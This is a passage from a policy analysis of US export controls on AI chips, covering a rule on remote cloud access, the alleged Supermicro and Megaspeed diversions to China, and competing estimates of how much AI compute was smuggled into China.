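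Congress has tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026, and Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. In May, Tan described the bill as having passed only the House. It would still add to the November rule by covering data centres inside the United States and letting BIS penalise cloud companies for the rental itself.

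### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS mainly argues that companies should not be able to use remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American hardware. If a model trained in Johor is as useful to a Chinese developer as one trained in Beijing, an export ban that stops only the training in Beijing achieves little. BIS did not quantify the compute involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

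The US government has more leverage over rented chips than over chips already in China, because a cloud company can cut off a tenant at any time but nobody can recall a chip that has been shipped. Tan sets out the argument that Washington should have saved the threat of a cutoff for a time when Chinese AI looked more dangerous, since it can use it only once. Rentals could also be a source of intelligence, because US surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. This applies mainly to American clouds, however, and much of the known renting was from companies in Asia.

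Another objection, that individual rentals are too small to matter, underestimates how much computing they provide. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could complete 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models, in about 50 days. Tencent's 15,000 could complete 10²⁶ in about 11 weeks. Tan understates INF Tech's capacity in saying that its chips could adapt a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

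The objections about cost and enforcement are stronger. Customer checks cost money, and a foreign data centre that finds them too burdensome may buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia has long argued that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Chinese companies now have few AI chips to spare for export, so the risk is more serious in the long run. BIS also has to process the applications and investigate false ones, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already struggling to keep up with its work on hardware exports.

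Operators' more immediate complaint is that the 90-day period may force them to break contracts that were lawful when they signed them. Tan reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators who thought they had followed the law now have to consider whether BIS might disagree.

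China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible because China restricted exports of rare earths when the United States extended other export controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in 2025. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The US government says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence rules.

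The rule has already affected business. SemiAnalysis, as summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December. It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. At the price per chip in Tencent's deal, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 B200s, or around 400,000 H100e. This is a rough figure because the contracts probably differ in length and price, but it is more than half of King's lower estimate for all Chinese renting. SemiAnalysis says Chinese developers may move training to chips in China and use foreign data centres to run finished models. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences.

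## Two alleged diversions: Supermicro and Megaspeed

Licensing records show where a seller sent its chips, but not whether they stayed there, so someone has to check after the sale. In two recent cases, these checks gave misleading or incomplete results. US prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and that most of them went to China while auditors looked at replicas. At Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes) than the company appears to have imported. No court has tried either case.

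### Checking the location, the user and the use

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes checks that could be in place within about a year. The report, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides them into three kinds:

- **End-location checks** test whether chips are still where they are allowed to be. An inspector can visit the site or direct a walk-through by video, which costs less but is easier to stage. Another method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal.
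- **End-user checks** test who is buying the chips or getting access to them. The seller searches company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted firms. This works as a screen before a sale, but it can't monitor the buyer afterwards.
- **End-use checks** test whether the chips are doing what the customer declared. A seller can compare the declaration with corporate records that show the customer's line of business.

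Only the location checks involve the chips themselves. The other two rely largely on documents about the customer, so a real cloud company with a plausible business could pass both and still sell some of its servers to someone else.

BIS can carry out any of these checks itself, or the exporter can, either voluntarily or because BIS makes it a condition of the export. Avellar's third candidate is an independent auditor accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. The exporter knows its customers best but loses money when it turns one away. BIS has no such conflict of interest, but it has far too few staff.

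In July 2026 Avellar found that BIS was struggling even with its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. According to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), Congress had approved an extra $44 million and more enforcement staff. For the 2027 fiscal year the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export control workforce. Avellar thinks even this would not fully close the gap. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers, more than the amount requested, went to China through a single buyer in a few weeks of 2025.

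Visits take so much labour that Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports and leave more routine checking to companies. That is sensible given BIS's budget, but it makes the quality of companies' own checks much more important.

Penalties are a poor measure of how well BIS checks AI chips. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. About $347 million of this came from the two cases against Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which involved chipmaking equipment and chip-design technology rather than AI chips.

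### The Supermicro indictment

Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

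Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. From there, prosecutors say, the servers went to buyers in China without a licence. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

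Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "most" of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted there. Epoch AI therefore models the diverted amount as anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

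To convert the money into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips and that half of them were B200s:

40,000 × 2.53 + 40,000 × 1 ≈ 141,000 H100e.

With the same mix of chips, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 of them, or 29,000 H100e, which is more than the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described in the first section.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial, which had been due in November 2026, will now take place in March 2027. The delay followed his lawyer's disclosure of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro,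 which might matter to his defence. Chang is still at large.

On 8 December prosecutors replaced the indictment with one that adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also at large. They allege that Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The new charges could delay Liaw's trial again.

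Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused had deceived the company and broken its rules. Supermicro cut ties with all three, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's broader trade compliance program. In April 2026 the company received a second subpoena from the US securities regulator, according to Gerut.

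### Holds, audits and an inspection

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. If the allegations are true, the compliance staff suspected the right customer, but senior people at the company overrode them. Outside auditors might have been harder to overrule, provided that the salespeople could not choose them.

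In August 2025, the company audited the places where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping its servers. Prosecutors say that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection and that the real machines were already in China. The $510 million worth of servers had been shipped by mid-May, so even a perfect audit in August would have been too late to stop them.

The US Commerce Department conducted its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it, and surveillance cameras recorded them. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it called this an attempt to pass the inspection but did not report what the inspectors concluded. The footage was useful evidence for a prosecution, but it was recorded months after the alleged shipments.

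Counting the servers in a warehouse and reading their labels shows only that the right number of labelled boxes is there. The first section described serial numbers on a random sample as good evidence that a declaration is correct, but this case suggests that inspectors also need to check what is inside the sampled servers. They could open some machines, or switch them on and have the chips prove their identity with their secret keys. Both take longer than counting servers and reading labels, particularly if the servers are still in their packaging.

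Electricity could have provided another test. By Epoch AI's figures for the power that servers need, running all 80,000 chips would have taken

40,000 × 2,090 watts + 40,000 × 1,453 watts ≈ 142 megawatts.

A customer using that much power has a large grid connection and an electricity bill, both of which an auditor can confirm with the utility. A lease shows only that someone signed for a space. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had far too little capacity to store or use the servers it bought. It could have said the servers were waiting to be installed, but that excuse would have become less believable as it kept ordering more.

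A seller's checks can also stop a diversion. Gerut describes charges against three other people, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly named false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance controls stopped that sale, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Unlike the Supermicro defendants, these three were outsiders with no authority over the people checking them.

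### 136,000 imported, 86,000 counted

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors*. Megaspeed soon committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. It rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules allowed such rentals until November 2026, so finding a Chinese company using the chips would not have shown that Megaspeed had done anything wrong.

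According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg's journalists used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to add up Megaspeed's imports from 2023 to November 2025. They found at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips were B200s, which puts their total computing power at about 111,000 H100e and their value at about $1.7 billion.

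This comparison is a better test of completeness than most in this field because it uses two separate sources, customs records of imports and Nvidia's count of the equipment. The gap would have appeared even if Megaspeed had given Nvidia a correct account of every server at its sites.

A gap doesn't prove diversion, however, because new chips can wait months for installation. Epoch AI's estimates imply that only 60 to 80 per cent of the world's stock was running at the end of 2025. The 86,000 GPUs are 63 per cent of Megaspeed's imports, and a fast-growing company that installs chips slowly could have a gap that large without breaking any rule.

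The delay is a weaker explanation if Nvidia made its count late in 2025. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, so chips supplied before then should mostly have been in place by the end of the year. Megaspeed may also have bought from other suppliers after June, or sold some chips lawfully to another company in the region. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips diverted starts at zero. If the missing chips were in storage, Megaspeed could settle much of the question by showing inspectors the warehouse.

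Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it follows US export controls, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In the same summary, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the chipmaker had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. By then, Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's "no sell" list for about six months. A seller may stop supplying a customer as a precaution, so the listing doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement, but it does make the statement less reassuring.

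As a location check, Nvidia's catalogue was good evidence that the 86,000 GPUs were present when Nvidia counted them, but it could not show where the rest were. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* notes, so it depends partly on those firms to know where its chips are.

The end-user check was no more conclusive. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia's answer concerned shareholders, while C4ADS looked for the people who ultimately benefit from the company, possibly through other firms, so both could be right. Possible ties to China also don't establish that someone there controls Megaspeed.

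### The investigation of Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

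The two departments did not disclose what the agents found. The check took place in Singapore, but according to customs data, the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The agents could question managers in Singapore and ask to see their records, but they could not count servers in another country.

Accounts differ on what happened to the Commerce Department's part of the investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the department stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked for the pause. Agencies commonly step back when prosecutors take over, and Commerce could have done so even if the lawyer also complained.

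Senior Democrats on two House committees requested records by 1 December on whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Nvidia had a conflict of interest in checking Megaspeed because it also wanted to sell to the company.

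Megaspeed said on the same day that it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously". It is not a defendant in the December indictment, but prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

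This connects the two cases, but it doesn't mean that Megaspeed is Company-1. In April Epoch AI had concluded that they appeared to be different firms, because reports named Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres, as Megaspeed's suppliers. Megaspeed could have been a client of the alleged scheme and Company-1 the intermediary. It is unclear whether any of the 50,000 missing GPUs were in the Supermicro servers, so the two totals may overlap.

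### Restricted chips in Chinese contracts

Chips missing from records in Southeast Asia may show up in Chinese ones. C4ADS looked for them in procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes in six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing, had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

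The chips were often a small part of a larger order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Its supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026.

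These contracts are evidence from the buyer's side, which sellers and American inspectors can't provide. They don't show when or how a chip entered China. The A100 has been under export controls since October 2022, but an A100 in a 2025 contract could have entered China lawfully before the controls and been resold since. Another of C4ADS's examples is a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded. Nvidia sold the A800 to China legally until late 2023.

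C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents. The 56 chips equal about 0.1 per cent of Megaspeed's gap. Public institutions publish contracts, but a private company that buys thousands of chips has no reason to. This method is therefore much better at showing that restricted chips are on sale in China than at finding the largest buyers.

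Tax records can reveal larger deals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese invoices show Sharetronic, which sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Most were Supermicro machines. At eight chips per server, the 300 servers would contain about 2,400 chips. The invoices do not make clear exactly which chips were sold or where they came from, so they do not connect Sharetronic to Company-1.

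### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Most of the alleged diversion took place outside the United States, where American inspectors need local help to enter a warehouse. Singapore has used its fraud laws, and police there arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. The servers had gone to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

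A fraud case can depend on whether the buyers lied to their suppliers, so prosecutors may not need to prove where the servers ended up. That makes it easier to bring than a case about the export itself, but who has the chips could remain unknown even after a conviction.

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or transhipping them through it needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The permits should give Malaysia a record of chips leaving that it can compare with its customs data on chips arriving, though the record would still omit shipments that exporters declare falsely.

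Some exporters apparently declare restricted GPUs openly. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Customs officers could have found these shipments in their own files, but finding a server declared under a false description would take a physical search.

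Taiwan makes the chips and, in the Supermicro case, was also a stop on the servers' route. In June 2025 its government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies to which Taiwanese firms can send strategic goods only with a permit. A list of named buyers would not have caught sales to Company-1, which presented itself as an ordinary customer in Southeast Asia. Gerut reports that BIS's new funding provides for an export control officer in Taiwan, who would be closer to the shipments than inspectors in Washington.

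## How many chips were smuggled to China: estimating what no record shows

No customs or sales record shows how many chips have been smuggled into China. Adding up the known cases doesn't give the total either, because prosecutors and journalists find only some of the smuggled chips, and some of what they allege may be false. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and somewhat more than xAI owned. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

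Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The diversion method starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain, and the resale method starts with chips on sale in China. Almost every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two methods should give similar totals.

### Twelve cases and the share that stays hidden

The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89 per cent of the total. The third largest case involves about 10,000 H100s, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed.

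To get from known cases to all smuggling, one divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. With 282,000 H100e of known cases, the total would be:

- 2.82 million H100e if the detection rate is 10 per cent
- 1.13 million if it is 25 per cent
- about 350,000 if it is 80 per cent

The first total is eight times the last, and the cases are the same in all three.

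Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, based partly on research into how much tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent) is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because detecting a shipment after the fact is easier than stopping it, and an investigator who catches a regular buyer can check the buyer's earlier orders.

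Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The model almost certainly uses the second. Epoch AI treats similar quantities as lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and the median of a lognormal range is the square root of the product of its ends. For 10 to 60 per cent that is √600 ≈ 24.5 per cent, which matches the median in the note, whereas 10 to 80 per cent would give 28.3 per cent.

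Dividing 282,000 by 24.5 per cent gives 1.15 million H100e, but the median for the diversion route is only about 530,000. The difference comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies to the cases first. It counts from half to all of the alleged Supermicro servers, and from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then multiplies everything by a factor for the accuracy of the reports, with a median of 80 per cent. Using midpoints, the calculation is roughly:

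- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,500
- the other ten cases: about 30,000
- all twelve after the accuracy discount: 191,500 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- total smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 625,000

The model also discounts the smaller cases individually, which could explain much of the remaining gap. Its 90 per cent range is 180,000 to 1.6 million. A detection rate of 10 per cent is enough by itself to put the estimate near the top of that range, since 153,000 divided by 10 per cent is 1.53 million.

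At the median rate, about 470,000 H100e would have gone undetected, more than three times what the Supermicro defendants' customer allegedly bought. That could mean several more schemes of the same size or a great many small ones. Large schemes involve more shipments, staff and paperwork, so investigators probably find them more often than small ones. If so, they have found a larger share of the compute than of the schemes, and the true total is lower than an estimate based on a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

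### Counting the sellers in China

Estimating smuggling from resales doesn't require a detection rate, because sellers in China have less reason to hide. Selling these chips is legal there, and customers have to be able to find the sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and interviewed 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000.

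Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range, on the same lognormal basis, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips.

A few very large sellers pull the average number of chips per seller above the median, so the expected total is higher than one based on the median seller. Epoch AI also allows for buyers who arrange imports without a seller. It assumes that 82 per cent of chips pass through the visible market, which would raise 117,000 to about 143,000.

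For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200 sellers because reporters published less about how many there were. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million of them through one reseller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

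The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakness is the estimate of chips per seller, which has a high end almost 60 times its low end. The reporters' interviews could more easily establish that a shop existed than how much it sold.

### Combining the two routes

Epoch AI runs both simulations many times and averages their results in pairs, giving more weight to the diversion route because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion route's 530,000 despite that weighting. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a single high result raises the average of its pair. For example, if one route gives 400,000 and the other 1.6 million, their simple average is a million, well above the median of either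 route.

Another reasonable method, taking the geometric mean of 530,000 and 700,000, would give a slightly lower figure of about 610,000. Giving extra weight to the diversion route would reduce it further. The difference is small compared with the range.

Combining the two routes also narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, above the low end of either route, because a low result from one is usually paired with a higher result from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two routes' errors are independent. However, the routes share some evidence, as five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resales, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That seems overconfident, because its own diversion route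 gives a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Three estimates from much of the same evidence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model includes two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy large numbers directly and send some of them to China.

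CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can easily exaggerate. A Chinese start-up founder had also estimated that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, but this was only an informed guess.

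ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table shows medians in H100e, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

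ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100, but in the CNAS model about a third were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's chip count for that year is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, at 280,000 against 216,000, and Epoch AI assumes that about half were the more powerful Blackwells. The evidence supports a large share of Blackwells. The Financial Times found that Blackwell B200s were the most widely available chips on the grey market, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also involve them.

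The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result directly, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their volumes in 2024 from CNAS. The Supermicro case influenced both later estimates, and news of it raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. People behind the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates also commented on Epoch AI's work before publication. All three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024, so if those reporters misjudged the market, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

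In CNAS's favour, its model included cloud companies acting as fronts before prosecutors or journalists publicised the allegations about Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed. Estimates have also tended to rise as evidence has accumulated. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put smuggling in 2024 at "tens of thousands" of high-performance Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI's later median for that year is 169,000 chips.

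CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who say that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. This figure is much larger than the smuggling estimates but isn't comparable to them, because Nvidia could lawfully sell such chips to China. The nearly 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count were legal purchases.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling happens on a large scale. When the Financial Times published its investigation in July 2025, the company said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed the idea of building data centres from smuggled products, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

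The first claim has not held up. By December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted that banned chips had leaked to China, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute*. The same page cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's top lawyer had testified to Congress about several Supermicro sales that Nvidia blocked because of concerns about the end users. Nvidia deserves credit for blocking suspicious sales, but doing so also means it had seen signs of a problem.

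Nvidia's second point is stronger. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Many of the sellers in the newspaper reports had only dozens of chips, so even if the total is 660,000 H100e, much of it may be in small groups of servers that would be hard to combine for a frontier training run. The alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed diversions were large enough for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but the public evidence doesn't show whether any buyer assembled one.

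### Customs records and other evidence since April

Trade statistics have since provided evidence that depends on neither reporters nor prosecutors. The author of Epoch AI's April estimate, Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion. At the price per H100e that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro servers, this would buy

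$3.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e.

Smuggling would explain why the gap is in this direction, because an exporter in Malaysia has much more reason to hide restricted chips from customs than an importer in China does. The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently, and if a server travels from Malaysia to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record Singapore as its destination. The servers may also include some from the two big cases, so adding their value to the April total could count some servers twice. Even so, 180,000 H100e through one country fits a total of several hundred thousand better than a total near 100,000.

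Seizures are tiny compared with the gap in the trade data. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia announced in October 2026 that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components. That is 0.4 per cent of the gap. C4ADS found $13.4 million of shipments in trade records, a similarly small amount.

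*No Red Flags*, from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the 945 H100e per megawatt calculated earlier for OpenAI's mix of chips, that is about 1.4 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range. If all the chips were Hoppers, it would be about 1 million. The 1.5 gigawatts may include chips that arrived in 2026, and it would represent fewer chips if it includes power for cooling. Even so, the estimate suggests that Epoch AI's median is more likely to be too low than too high.

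### China's total at the end of 2025

Smuggled chips are one of three sources of the AI compute inside China. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for the other two.

| Source | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| of which Huawei | about 700,000 | not estimated separately |
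| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The medians add up to about 1.8 million H100e with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, or 2.0 million with Epoch AI's. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the higher total, though their share would range from 18 to 54 per cent across Epoch AI's range. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100e abroad. Including those brings the total to about 2.8 million, which is ChinaTalk's overall figure, or 3.0 million with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

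Legal purchases are the best documented because the sellers are public companies. They include about 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100 equivalents) that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers bought before the October 2022 controls, and 32,500 of AMD's MI308X chips (about 22,000 H100 equivalents). The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide.

Alibaba's chip unit was a distant second to Huawei among the Chinese makers, with an estimated 470,000 chips, or only 70,500 H100e. The conversions to H100e use the makers' own specifications, and outsiders have tested few of the chips.

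There is also an official figure. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, where one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If officials counted 16-bit operations, this equals

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

That is slightly below both totals. Subtracting legal purchases and Chinese production would leave about 240,000 H100e for smuggled chips, if officials included every chip, which they may not have. If they counted 8-bit operations, the total would be 800,000 H100e, far less than ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese production combined.

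Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a later estimate, based on customs records and published in October 2026, that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, counting chips made there. The 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e in the table would be 9 to 10 per cent of the world total of 20.2 million. The two estimates agree well, though they may cover somewhat different periods.

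### Huawei's chips and where their parts came from

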